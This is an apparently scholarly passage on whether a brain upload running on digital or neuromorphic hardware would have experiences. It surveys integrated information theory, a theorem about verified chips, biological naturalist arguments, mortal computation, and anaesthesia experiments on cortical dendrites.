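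### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), and Christof Koch, also a neuroscientist, is one of its most prominent advocates. The theory starts from experience instead of from brains. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five properties that they believe every experience has: it exists for the subject who has it, is specific, is unified, has definite borders, and has a structure. They look for physical systems whose causes and effects have the same five properties. For example, because experience is unified, the system's power to affect itself must be more than the separate powers of its parts. The system can be made of any material as long as its causes and effects have these properties.

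Two switches, A and B, can illustrate integration. Each is either on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If the pair's four possible states are equally likely, someone who knows the current state of both switches can predict the next state of both, which is worth 2 bits of information (one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers). Someone who knows only A's state learns nothing about A's next state, because A is about to copy B, and the same is true of B. The pair as a whole therefore carries 2 bits of information about its own next state, while each switch alone carries none about its own.

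Now suppose that B still copies A, but an outside source sets A at random. The pair's current state gives 1 bit of information about its next state, because A determines what B will be, but neither switch's state gives any information about its own next state. The whole still gives more information than its parts, even though B never affects A. IIT accounts for the direction of influence by cutting connections in one direction at a time, replacing them with random noise, and finding the cut that changes the system least. The system's integration is the amount it loses under that cut.

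| How the switches work | Whole predicts | Each part predicts about itself | Lost by cutting A to B | Lost by cutting B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B copies A, and A is random | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The one-way pair scores zero because it has no connection from B to A to cut. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that any network in which signals only flow forward has zero integration and no experience, however complicated its behaviour.

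The current measure is more elaborate, and the numbers in the table are not values of it. It covers what could have led to a system's present state as well as what could follow. It is expressed in ibits, which weight the information in a transition by the transition's probability. To find what has experiences, one has to compare sets of parts, at different levels of detail and over different lengths of time, and pick the set with the most integration, which IIT calls a complex. Another number, Φ (phi), measures how much experience a complex has. It adds up the causes and effects specified by every combination of the complex's units, and the ways those causes and effects overlap. Φ can differ enormously between systems of the same size. *From cacophony to hierarchy* compares two networks of six units each. The one that is mostly one-way has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, and the one full of loops has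 a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, so support for the theory has to come from experiments that test its predictions indirectly. Researchers' calculations for computers show what would follow for uploads if the theory were true.

### A network of four units and its simulator

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated star. A computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself, and they think that a computer simulating a conscious brain doesn't acquire the brain's consciousness. This comparison alone repeats the storm analogy, but they add that the computer is as real as the brain and that its physical parts should therefore be analysed. They suspect that it would form many tiny complexes with very little Φ, because each component in a digital circuit connects directly to only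 a few others.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out using a network of four on-off units in place of a brain. The units affect one another through loops. They designed a computer with 117 units to simulate the network.

The computer uses a simple version of the stored-program design, or von Neumann architecture, found in ordinary computers. Some of its units hold the current state of the simulated network. Others hold a program that specifies the network's next state for each possible current state. A switching circuit uses the program and the current state to find the next state, and a clock determines when the stored state changes. The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the network, and its state matches the network's after every step, indefinitely.

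The four-unit network forms a single complex with a Φ of 391.25 ibits. The computer as a whole has zero integration and breaks down into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

Marshall and colleagues report that the mismatch remains when one considers larger components over longer periods instead of transistor-sized parts, as a defender of uploads might suggest. The larger units that qualify under IIT don't correspond to the units of the simulated network, and signals still have to pass through bottlenecks. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit network, its causal structure stayed much the same, even though the new network's was very unlike the old one's. One could in principle enlarge the computer to simulate a system of any size, but they argue that it would remain fragmented.

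So if IIT is right, an upload on a computer like this would not have the original person's experiences. Fragments of the computer might still have minimal experiences, since Tononi and Koch think that even a light sensor with a memory element could have one, but these would have nothing to do with the simulated person's life. An advocate of the theory told Communications of the ACM that it makes no difference whether such a machine is simulating a human brain, simulating the weather or playing poker.

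*From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that the computer in this calculation matches the network's outputs but uses a different algorithm. In this respect it is a poor model of an upload, since a brain emulation would work much more like a brain. Because the algorithms differ, computational functionalists can accept the result. They don't claim that two systems with the same outputs must have the same experiences.

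I doubt this difference would make the upload conscious under IIT, because the fragmentation comes from the hardware, not the program.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes the more general point that, on IIT, two systems can go through the same overall sequence of internal states and still differ in causal structure. But the calculation covers only 117 units, while a real processor has billions of transistors and many circuits working at once. Extending the calculation to a real processor relies on an argument about architecture, and nobody has measured the result.

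The calculation is also no evidence that IIT is true, and a functionalist could equally treat the result as a reason to reject the theory. Tononi and Koch point out that for any network with loops, one can build a larger one-way network that gives nearly the same outputs over a limited time but has zero Φ. They conclude that behaviour is a poor guide to experience in machines. Critics conclude from the same fact that no behavioural experiment could support the theory.

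### The case for neuromorphic hardware

IIT allows for conscious machines. *The Problem with Phi* reports Tononi and Koch's view that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, but an equivalent emulation on a von Neumann computer would not. Koch goes further in the abstract of a CBMM talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, saying that building human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic hardware.

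If integrated information theory (IIT) is right, ordinary computers couldn't give an upload experiences, because they lack the necessary pattern of physical connections. A neuron in the cortex receives signals from thousands of others and sends signals to thousands more, and all of them are active in parallel. A neuromorphic chip could give each artificial neuron its own circuit and physical connections, so that changing one neuron would directly affect many others without a shared processor in between. This pattern doesn't require carbon, metabolism or a cortex with six layers, so many kinds of brain, and perhaps some machines, could have it.

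This is still a prediction. Marshall and colleagues propose to repeat their analysis on a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a small network, and they list several possible results. The machine might have hardly any integrated structure. It might have a rich structure that matches the simulated network's, as someone hoping to be uploaded would want. Or its structure might be rich but unrelated to the network's, in which case the upload would have experiences, but not the ones it described. This analysis is harder than the one for the ordinary computer, whose bottlenecks keep Φ low and also allow shortcuts in calculating it.

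Neuromorphic chips don't all have the right wiring either. In some, a single digital circuit updates many artificial neurons in turn, which brings back the bottleneck.

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one assumes that a chip only has to do what the neuron did, but on IIT the inside of the chip matters too. A group of small parts counts as one larger unit only if the group is itself integrated, and a chip that is a miniature von Neumann computer might not be. Joe's experience could then shrink as chips replaced his neurons, even though he would still praise the bright shirts as before.

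Consciousness could even shrink suddenly. Chalmers dismissed sudden loss partly because any cut-off would be arbitrary, but IIT provides one that isn't. Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the 200 million fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. They predict that at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two, because each half would then have a higher Φ than the whole. This weakens one premise of the fading argument but doesn't make Joe's mistake more believable, so defenders of IIT still have to accept that a rational person could be badly wrong about what they are feeling.

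### A theorem about verified chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary computers with a different argument. They start from the premise that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that a conscious system changes over time in a different way than it would without consciousness. They illustrate the term with a theory that predicts how a car moves when someone steers and brakes. Unlike the colour of the seats, a heavy box in the boot is dynamically relevant because it changes the car's path.

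They wrote about AI systems, but the argument applies equally to an upload on standard processors. Engineers verify these processors in two stages. Before manufacture, they check that the physics of the design will carry out the specified computation. Afterwards, they test that the finished chips really do so. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Because of this verification, two things carry out the same specified computation: what the chip actually does, and what physics alone predicts it will do.
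2. Suppose the upload is conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether software is conscious depends only on the computation and not on physical details below it.
3. The upload would therefore also be conscious if the chip did exactly what physics alone predicts, since the computation would be the same.
4. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system does exactly what physics alone predicts.
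5. That is a contradiction, so if consciousness is dynamically relevant, the upload isn't conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig consider several possible exceptions to their result. Chips sometimes deviate from their specification because verification is imperfect, but these faults are mostly random, and Kleiner and Ludwig would expect consciousness to have systematic effects. If a chip followed probabilities instead of fixed rules, consciousness could influence which outcome occurs on a given occasion but not how often each outcome occurs, and they doubt that this is enough. They think quantum computers could be an exception if consciousness is related to quantum measurement. They also deny that their result excludes consciousness in every deterministic system. In their view, the result applies to a processor because its designers have forced it to follow a formal specification in which consciousness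 plays no part.

The most disputable premise is dynamical relevance. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that the science of consciousness depends on it. In a typical experiment, someone presses a button to indicate whether they saw an image. If seeing the image made no difference to the button press or to the recordings of brain activity, the results would not be evidence about experience. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't prove consciousness is dynamically relevant, and shows only that studying it would otherwise make no sense.

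However, the theorem requires much more than the experiment does. It works only if conscious systems depart from what fundamental physics predicts, which for practical purposes means quantum theory. Nobody has found neurons doing this. A physicalist can agree that people press the button because they saw the image, and add that seeing the image is a process in their neurons. On this view, the experience made a difference because they would not have pressed the button without that process, even though every neuron obeyed ordinary physics.

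One step in Kleiner and Ludwig's proof is that anything dynamically relevant at a higher level of description is also relevant at every lower level. This step works only if the higher-level theory agrees with the lower-level one about how the system behaves. It fails if the higher-level theory has merely left something out. For example, a car carrying a box departs from the predictions of a theory that ignores the load, but not from those of a theory that tracks every atom in the car and the box.

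Defenders of IIT would also reject the assumption that only the computation matters, though they like the conclusion. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that consciousness isn't dynamically relevant in IIT's mathematics, which takes a system's physical behaviour as given and calculates the experience from it. They think the mathematics needs revising. As both arguments stand, someone who accepts one has a reason to doubt the other, so together they don't make a stronger case against uploads on ordinary computers.

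Brain emulation could give some evidence about dynamical relevance. If consciousness makes neurons depart from known physics, an emulation based only on known physics should behave differently from the brain, however good the scan was. An emulation that behaved correctly would therefore count against the theorem's main premise. Incorrect behavior would be harder to interpret, because an emulation can also fail for many ordinary reasons.

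### Running slowly or in serial steps

An upload might need an hour of computing for each second of simulated life, with each processor working through millions of neurons in turn. Computational functionalists have no reason to think this would prevent experience, because running a computation slowly doesn't change what is computed. The upload wouldn't notice the delay unless it could compare its own time with the outside world's. Searle's man with the valves also works slowly, one step at a time, but speeding him up wouldn't answer Searle's objection. He would still be running the same program, and on Searle's view the system would still lack the brain's causal powers.

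According to IIT, slowness and serial processing have very different effects. Tononi and Koch expect human experience to depend on what neurons do over roughly a hundred milliseconds, because they think integration is highest at that timescale. That timescale comes from human neurons, and other conscious systems could have different ones. If a neuromorphic machine had the brain's causal structure but every part ran a thousand times slower, its integration should peak at around a hundred seconds. The theory seems to allow such a machine to have the same experiences, spread over a longer time.

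A faster serial computer would still lack the brain's causal structure. In Findlay and colleagues' example, the units that represent the network hold their old values while the computer works out the network's next state, and they influence one another only through the shared circuit. Treating the eight updates as a single step doesn't remove that circuit. Adding processors would shorten the wait, but it would bring an upload closer to the brain's causal structure only if the extra hardware also gave the simulated neurons separate physical parts and direct connections.

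Tononi and Koch think that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they *could* fire, but that neurons which a drug has prevented from firing do not. A neuromorphic upload might therefore still have an experience while all its neurons happened to be silent, but it would not have one with its power off. For a computational functionalist, the natural view is that experience stops when the computation is paused and continues when it resumes, with no gap from the upload's point of view.

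Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem applies whether a chip is fast or slow, serial or parallel, because engineers verify all such chips against a specification. It would even exclude a digital neuromorphic chip with a separate circuit for every neuron, the kind of machine IIT's advocates consider most promising, if the chip's makers had verified it in the usual way.

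## Arguments that experience needs biological mechanisms

If integrated information theory is right, the layout of an upload's hardware matters a great deal, but whether the hardware is alive does not. Biological naturalists think something about living brains matters too, but they disagree about what it is. Godfrey-Smith (2026) suggests large-scale brain dynamics, and thinks there are now reasons to doubt that a system's physical make-up is irrelevant to whether it has a mind. Other writers have proposed a body that maintains itself, signalling that is partly chemical, computation that mixes continuous and discrete processes, and computation that is inseparable from its hardware.

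It is easy to find features that brains have and computers lack. Brains are wet, for instance. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in a commentary on Seth's article, set out what an argument from such a feature has to establish. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical review of the article, gives Dung's version:

1. Only living systems can have a certain feature, F.
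2. F is necessary for experience.
3. So only living systems can have experiences.

Someone who doubts only that an upload in a data centre would feel anything needs only a weaker first premise, that ordinary computers lack F. They still need the second premise, and Dung thinks Seth gives no good reason to accept it for any of the features he discusses.

### A body that keeps itself alive

Seth's argument starts with perception. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses. It compares its predictions with the actual signals and uses the mismatch, called prediction error, to improve its next prediction. Seth thinks that what you consciously see is the brain's current best guess about what is causing the signals. The brain can also reduce the error by acting so that the signals come to match the prediction,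 which is called active inference.

The brain also predicts what is happening inside the body, and Seth thinks these predictions are more for control than for accuracy. A prediction about blood pressure works as a target, which the brain meets by changing the blood pressure. When you stand up, for example, the brain briefly raises your blood pressure to keep you from fainting. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are what this kind of prediction feels like. That would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas seeing a chair mostly feels like an object being there. He also speculates that all other experience might rest on a shapeless feeling of simply being alive.

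The argument then moves from the body to its cells, including neurons, which work continuously to keep themselves intact. Biologists call cells autopoietic, or self-producing, because they keep rebuilding their own components and the membrane that separates them from their surroundings. A car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself, and neither does a computer. Seth argues that what a cell is can't be separated from what it does.

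To connect cells with perception, Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A living thing can survive only in a narrow range of states, so over time it has to avoid signals that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. The "surprise" of a signal *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the signal's probability according to the creature's model of the world. A signal with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. The creature can't calculate surprise directly, but it can calculate a related quantity, the variational free energy:

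*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D* measures how far the creature's current guess about the causes of the signal is from the best guess its model allows. It is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise. If *D* is 0.5 for the one-in-a-hundred signal, *F* is about 5.1. A creature that keeps *F* low therefore keeps surprise low. Under some simplifying assumptions, lowering *F* amounts to reducing prediction errors, which is what the brain was said to do when it perceived a chair. Seth concludes that staying alive and perceiving are continuous, and that experience grows out of both.

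Seth thinks the connection may be physical as well as mathematical. Metabolism involves free energy in the older, thermodynamic sense, and erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, so any brain that updates its guesses must use energy to do so. He acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to interpret the equivalence between the two kinds of free energy, and about the larger claims of the free energy principle.

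This last connection is the weakest part of the argument. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit applies to laptops as well as brains. Statistical software minimises variational free energy without metabolising anything, and Seth agrees that computers can and do run predictive processing as an algorithm. A faithful upload would predict the heart rate of its simulated body just as the original brain predicted the heart rate of its real body. So an upload would have everything that the first half of the argument requires, and would lack only the real self-maintenance in the second half.

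Seth distinguishes a modest version of his view from a strong one. On the modest version, we can understand human experience only by remembering that humans are living organisms. That could be true even if uploads had experiences. For example, an upload might feel fear because its original's ancestors had to avoid predators, even though predators are no threat to the upload. On the strong version, which Seth favours, experience depends on living material, so an upload would need hardware that was in some sense alive. A simulated cell that rebuilds its simulated membrane doesn't rebuild the server it runs on. A neuromorphic chip doesn't rebuild itself either, however much its signals resemble a brain's. Seth allows that a robot could have real needs for energy and repair and regulate itself to meet them, but he doesn't count this as self-production.

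According to the review of Seth's article, Schwitzgebel disagrees, saying that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. Whether he is right depends on how strictly one reads the definition of autopoiesis, because a computer can repair its own files but can't make its own transistors.

Other commentators dispute the premise that self-maintenance is necessary for experience. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people use the same living bodies to digest food, fight infections and sleep dreamlessly. Fleming and Shea object that Seth offers no test of whether the features he describes occur only where there is consciousness.

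Yeast is not a counterexample to Seth's view, because he says only that life is necessary for experience, not that it is sufficient. Human experience needs blood flow to the brain, for example, even though blood also flows there during dreamless sleep. But the commentators are right that this leaves Seth with too little evidence. When a brain's metabolism stops, its experiences stop, but so does everything else the brain does. No known creature has a working brain without metabolism, so we can't check in biology whether experience needs metabolism directly or only because neurons need it to work. A working upload would be the first case where we could check, but people would dispute its reports of experience.

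### Chemical signals between neurons

Block makes a more tentative case in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), using the distinction between a role and its realiser, the mechanism that fills the role. Fragility is a role that glass and cast iron share, because both break when hit. Glass breaks because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks, so the role has a different realiser in each. Computational functionalists think that consciousness is a role too. Block thinks that it may instead depend on the mechanism that fills the role in animals.

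By "mechanism" Block means the process, not the material it runs on. He separated his view from Seth's on this point in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll said that it might matter that an abacus and an electronic calculator add by different processes, but not whether the abacus was made of iron or wood, and Block agreed. Neurons fire by moving ions such as potassium and calcium, and Block said that other ions might work too. He also left open that the same mechanism might somehow be built in silicon.

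Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. A signal usually travels along a neuron as an electrical pulse and then crosses to the next neuron as a chemical. A computer's signals have no chemical stage. Block's evidence that this stage matters comes from early animal evolution. Biologists have long disagreed about whether sponges or comb jellies, which are gelatinous sea animals, branched off from all other animals first, and a 2023 study in *Nature* favoured comb jellies. Sponges have no nervous system, while comb jellies have one that, on Block's account, is almost purely electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets the senses. Every animal that people seriously think might be conscious, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical nervous system. So an almost purely electrical nervous system did evolve, but it didn't lead to animals with complex behaviour or, arguably,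 to animals with experiences.

The two branches of the animal family tree being compared differ in many ways besides their synapses. Even if chemical synapses explain the difference, they might do so by making brains more capable. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on Block's paper, reports that he considers two ways this could happen. One is inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but Block admits that some electrical synapses can do this too. The other is learning, which in animal brains depends on chemical synapses. An upload wouldn't need real chemicals to learn, because the computer could change the simulated synapses by the same rules. If chemistry mattered only because it enabled learning, the history of comb jellies would be evidence about the role, not its realiser. Block regards the matter as open.

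The same post discusses the complaint, which it credits to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, that Block hasn't identified a mechanism. It adds that any realiser also has a role at a finer level of detail. Ions, for instance, matter to a neuron because of what they do to its voltage. Block's concession about other ions makes this objection harder to answer. If anything that does the same job can replace potassium, then the job seems to be what matters, and a detailed enough emulation could include it. Block could reply that the job has to be physically done and not merely calculated, but that is the general dispute about simulating and realising, which comb jellies don't help to settle.

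Block told Carroll that he has no really strong evidence for a biological requirement and considers it about as plausible as computational functionalism. According to the review of Seth's article, Block has also changed his mind about his earlier charge that the neuron-replacement argument begs the question.

If Block's suggestion is right, an upload on a digital computer or a purely electronic neuromorphic chip would lack the necessary mechanism. A device that passed signals between its parts with ions in a fluid might have it. Such a device wouldn't need to copy anything specific to mammals, since flies have chemical synapses too. Block thinks that focusing on biological mechanisms improves the case for consciousness in simple animals, whereas focusing on computation improves the case for consciousness in sophisticated machines. A functionalist who thinks flies have experiences should think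 an upload of a fly does too, because it would match the fly in computation, even though its chemistry would be completely different.

### Continuous processes and entangled scales

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position they call biological computationalism, which lies between Seth's and the functionalists'. They think that brains compute, but in a way that digital machines do not, and that consciousness probably depends on this difference.

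Milinkovic and Aru describe three features of biological computation. First, it combines discrete events with continuous change. A neuron either spikes or doesn't, but the spike arises from voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly, including in the neuron's branches, as do the electric fields around it. Second, processes at different scales affect each other. Molecules affect cells and circuits, which affect the molecules in turn, so no single level contains "the program". Third, the brain's metabolism supplies limited energy. They see the interaction between scales as a way for the brain to work within that limit.

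Parts of this idea are older. Seth notes that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had already defined neural computation as a mixture of continuous and discrete signalling. If the brain's scales are entangled, the brain lacks the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes. Seth describes a way to make this precise. A system is closed at a large scale if knowing its small-scale details wouldn't improve predictions of what happens at that scale. Computers are designed to be closed in this way, but brains may be only partly closed, or not closed at all. Researchers have developed measures that could help to test this.

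The argument that experience requires these features is that the brain has no separate algorithm that anyone could extract and run elsewhere. If the computation and the physical process are the same thing, a digital machine running an abstracted version leaves something out. It is less clear that it leaves out experience, because brains also use entangled, energy-saving processes to control breathing and do much other unconscious work. Michel's objection to Seth therefore applies here too.

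Digital computers represent continuous quantities with rounded numbers, but engineers can make the rounding errors much smaller than a neuron's own noise. A skeptic then has to explain why experience would depend on differences too small for the brain to register reliably. Entangled scales are a bigger practical problem, because the emulation might have to model molecules as well as cells. That could greatly increase the computing power an upload needs, or make uploading impractical, but it wouldn't show that a successful upload would feel nothing.

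Once the emulation is that detailed, the simulated brain has entangled scales, in the sense that changing a few simulated molecules can change the activity of a whole simulated region. The computer running it still doesn't have them, so Milinkovic and Aru's view counts against such an upload only if the hardware itself must. Neuromorphic hardware could come closer to meeting that requirement. Some neuromorphic chips communicate with spikes and some use continuously varying currents, so a chip that did both would physically mix discrete and continuous processes.

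Energy limits are the least convincing of the three as a requirement. They may explain why brains evolved as they did, but what shaped the brain's design is not necessarily part of what makes it conscious. The review of Seth's article similarly says that greater energy efficiency would make a computer more like a brain, but would not be a reason to think it more likely to be conscious.

### Mortal computation

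The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation in 2022 as a way to save energy. Ordinary computing is "immortal" because a program can outlive any machine that runs it. The same program gives the same result on different hardware only because the hardware keeps correcting errors, which uses energy. Hinton proposed giving this up and letting each device learn to use its own physical quirks. The learned settings would then be useless on any other device, and would be lost when the original device stopped working.

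Seth applies this argument to brains. Brains use so little energy for what they do that they can't be constantly correcting errors. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, so there is no guarantee that the same computations can run on silicon. Seth finds this argument provocative because it assumes that the mind is computational and still gives a reason to doubt that ordinary computers could be conscious.

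Mortal computation doesn't require life. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable silicon chips. Some configurations worked only because of where the components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. These chips, which anybody could buy, were doing something close to mortal computation. An analogue neuromorphic chip could do the same.

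A computation is mortal if its settings can't simply be moved to another machine, and nobody has explained why that should affect what the machine feels. Seth says he knows of no theory of consciousness that uses the idea.

It matters more for copying a particular person. If each neuron has learned to work with its own quirks, a scan that recorded only the strength of each synapse would be like one of Thompson's configurations loaded onto the wrong chip. The emulation would need to include the quirks. Hinton suggested passing on what a mortal device has learned by training a second device to give the same outputs. This isn't good enough for an upload, because it would produce something like the chatbot trained on a diary.

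Seth discusses a 2024 argument by Johannes Kleiner that if computational functionalism is true, the computations that matter for consciousness must be mortal, so standard digital systems can't be conscious. Yet on some versions of functionalism, a good enough digital simulation of those computations would also be conscious. Seth suggests two ways to resolve this conflict. The simulation may perform a different computation from the one it simulates, even if the results match, or computational functionalism may be false. Anyone who chooses the first option needs to say how similar two computations must be to count as the same, which is the problem of grain again.

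### Two kinds of biological naturalism

Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), sorts biological naturalists by whether they think an upload without the right biology would do anything differently. He focuses on what he calls broad-brush abilities, which include anything easy to observe from outside, as well as general capacities such as storing long-term memories, combining words in new ways, or finding the edges of an object in a camera image.

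On what Schwitzgebel calls Flavor One, ordinary computers can't achieve some broad ability that consciousness requires, so an upload of a frog would fail at something frogs can do. On Flavor Two, the upload might do everything a frog does and still feel nothing, because consciousness needs some fine-grained process that the computer lacks. Schwitzgebel reads Searle as holding Flavor Two, Godfrey-Smith as holding Flavor One, and Block as exploring both. Seth is harder to place, since he lists possible effects of biology on intelligence but focuses mainly on experience.

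A defender of Flavor One has to show that some ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could never realistically have it. Schwitzgebel thinks both will be difficult to show. Most of the abilities that scientists have proposed, such as monitoring one's own mental states or making information available across the whole mind, look like things a computer could do. Computers mostly work in discrete steps, but they are fast enough to approximate continuous and parallel processes well. They are still not very good at moving around a complicated world in real time, as a frog does, but he expects them to improve unless someone finds a reason in principle why they can't.

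A different problem for Flavor Two is that if two systems learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well but only one is conscious, consciousness seems to make no difference to any of the abilities people associate with it. Schwitzgebel doesn't say this is impossible, but he thinks anyone who believes it should argue for it.

Block's distinction provides a partial answer. Different realisers can fill the same role, so experience might do a job in animals that something without experience does in machines, just as animals get around on legs and cars on wheels. Consciousness could therefore be useful in animals even if machines can do without it. But this gives no reason to think that an upload would do the job without experience.

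### The argument from aliens

Schwitzgebel's other objection to Flavor Two comes from work with Jeremy Pober. The observable universe is so large that creatures with sophisticated behaviour have plausibly evolved in it many times, on many different substrates. Schwitzgebel and Pober appeal to the Copernican principle, the presumption that our place in the universe isn't special. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only we, or we and a few others, were conscious. So consciousness probably doesn't require our exact biochemistry. Anyone who accepts that some differences in substrate don't rule out consciousness then has to explain why a computer chip is too different.

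Nobody has observed any such aliens, so the premise about varied substrates is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. If it is right, it counts heavily against the claim that experience requires detailed features of mammalian brains, because evolution on another planet would be very unlikely to produce a six-layered neocortex. It is also some evidence against Block's view, unless most alien nervous systems use something like electrochemical signalling.

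The argument about aliens hardly affects Seth's view. Aliens that evolved would presumably maintain themselves and take in energy, whatever their chemistry, and Seth doesn't think life has to be based on carbon. He can accept that all of them might be conscious and still deny that a data centre is. He can also explain why he draws the line there, since being alive is a much less arbitrary criterion than having particular amino acids. The argument would count against Seth only if the aliens weren't alive, and such aliens would probably be machines that other creatures had built.

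Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the presumption to all machines. The second half of their paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026), is about robots designed to imitate the outward signs of human consciousness. It argues that these signs are poor evidence of consciousness, because the design explains them whether or not the robot feels anything.

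An upload is hard to classify under this distinction. Its makers set out to copy a human, and it will talk about its feelings as the original did, but it will do so because they copied the internal causes of that behaviour. An emulation that works for the same reasons the brain did, down to the level of neurons, seems much less like a mimic than a chatbot that learned from a diary, which plainly is one. The Mimicry Argument therefore gives less reason to distrust an upload than to distrust a chatbot, although someone who believes in Flavor Two will say that the emulation still copied the wrong things.

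### Which links to biology would rule out a conscious upload

Many discoveries could tie consciousness closely to biology without bearing on whether uploads would have experiences. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, tries to identify the claim that would bear on this. He calls it the biological requirement, the claim that given the actual laws of nature, nothing can have an experience without having a biological state.

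Several different views imply that experience needs biological mechanisms. One is that experiences are identical to biological states. Another is that biological states produce experiences, which are distinct from those states. On a hybrid view, an experience depends partly on biology and partly on something else, such as a relation to objects in the environment. On a functionalist version, experience depends only on a pattern of causes and effects but, by a law of nature, only a working brain can produce that pattern. Refuting any one of these views would not refute the others, so an argument that experiences are not identical to brain states gives very little support to the claim that uploads would have experiences.

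Weaker links between consciousness and biology don't imply that consciousness requires biology. Suppose neuroscientists found a brain state that was present in people whenever they were conscious and absent whenever they weren't. The state might matter only because of its function, which a machine could share, or machines might become conscious through some silicon state that no human could be in. Saad's most relevant example concerns recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages. If experience required a special kind of recurrent processing found only in brains and in machines that emulate them, consciousness would be closely linked to biology, but discovering this would improve the prospects for conscious machines, provided they were emulations.

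By this standard, only the strong version of Seth's view clearly includes a biological requirement, and even that version allows artificial hardware that is alive. Block's view includes one only if nothing outside biology could have the relevant mechanism, which he doesn't claim. Mortal computation and the features that Milinkovic and Aru describe could in principle occur in machines that aren't alive. If one of those proposals is right, an upload would need unusual hardware but not living tissue.

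The entries below concern what the hardware physically has. A digital computer could simulate every feature in the table, at some level of detail.

| Proposed feature | Ordinary digital computer | Neuromorphic hardware | Other hardware that might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating a real body (Seth) | Only if it controls a robot that has to meet its own needs for energy and repair | Only on the same condition | Robots that have to keep themselves running |
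| Self-production (Seth) | No on Seth's definition; arguably yes on Schwitzgebel's | No, unless the chip could rebuild itself | Synthetic cells, or life with a different chemistry |
| Electrochemical signalling (Block) | No | No, if the chip is purely electronic | Devices that signal with ions in a fluid |
| Mixed discrete and continuous processes (Milinkovic and Aru) | No; it approximates continuous values by rounding | Yes, if the chip combines spikes with analogue currents | Other analogue devices |
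| Entangled scales shaped by scarce energy (Milinkovic and Aru) | No; designers keep the levels apart | Perhaps partly, in analogue chips | Living neurons connected to electronics |
| Mortal computation (Hinton) | No, in normal use | Yes, if each analogue chip learns to use its own quirks | Reprogrammable chips configured as Thompson's were |

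## Experiments that remove and restore consciousness in mammals

Anaesthetists remove and restore consciousness every day. Neuroscientists can do the same to animals while recording from single cells, which lets them find out which features of a mammal's brain consciousness depends on. It is harder to say what their results mean for uploads. An upload might need the feature itself, such as a real electric field, or only the feature's effect on the rest of the brain, which software could calculate.

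An ideal experiment would block part of a neuron and use an electrode to make the cell fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. If the animal behaved differently, the blocked part must do something besides control firing, and an emulation would have to include that too. If the animal behaved as before, someone could still claim that it now felt less. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this claim, because every test of consciousness relies on what subjects say or do. Experiments can therefore show that an emulation needs more detail, but they can't show that it needs real biology. The biology could still matter, since this may only be a limit on what anyone can find out.

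### Dendrites that stop passing signals on

The large pyramidal neurons in the fifth layer of the neocortex have two sets of branches, called dendrites. The basal dendrites spread out near the cell body and receive signals travelling forward from the senses. A long apical dendrite reaches the surface of the cortex, where it receives feedback from other cortical areas and from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex.

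In 2020, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested how anaesthesia affects the connection between the two ends of these cells. They used light to excite the far tips of the apical dendrites in mice. This made the cell bodies fire strongly when the mice were awake but not when they were under anaesthesia, as described in Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. Three different anaesthetics had the same effect. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* lists ketamine, isoflurane and urethane as drugs that make these dendrites less excitable. Anaesthetics differ widely in their chemistry, so an effect that several of them share is a good candidate for how they remove consciousness.

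Under anaesthesia, signals can still travel forward through the brain fairly normally, but feedback breaks down. Uncoupling apical dendrites would also explain this pattern if feedback arrives mostly through them, because it would block feedback without affecting forward signals.

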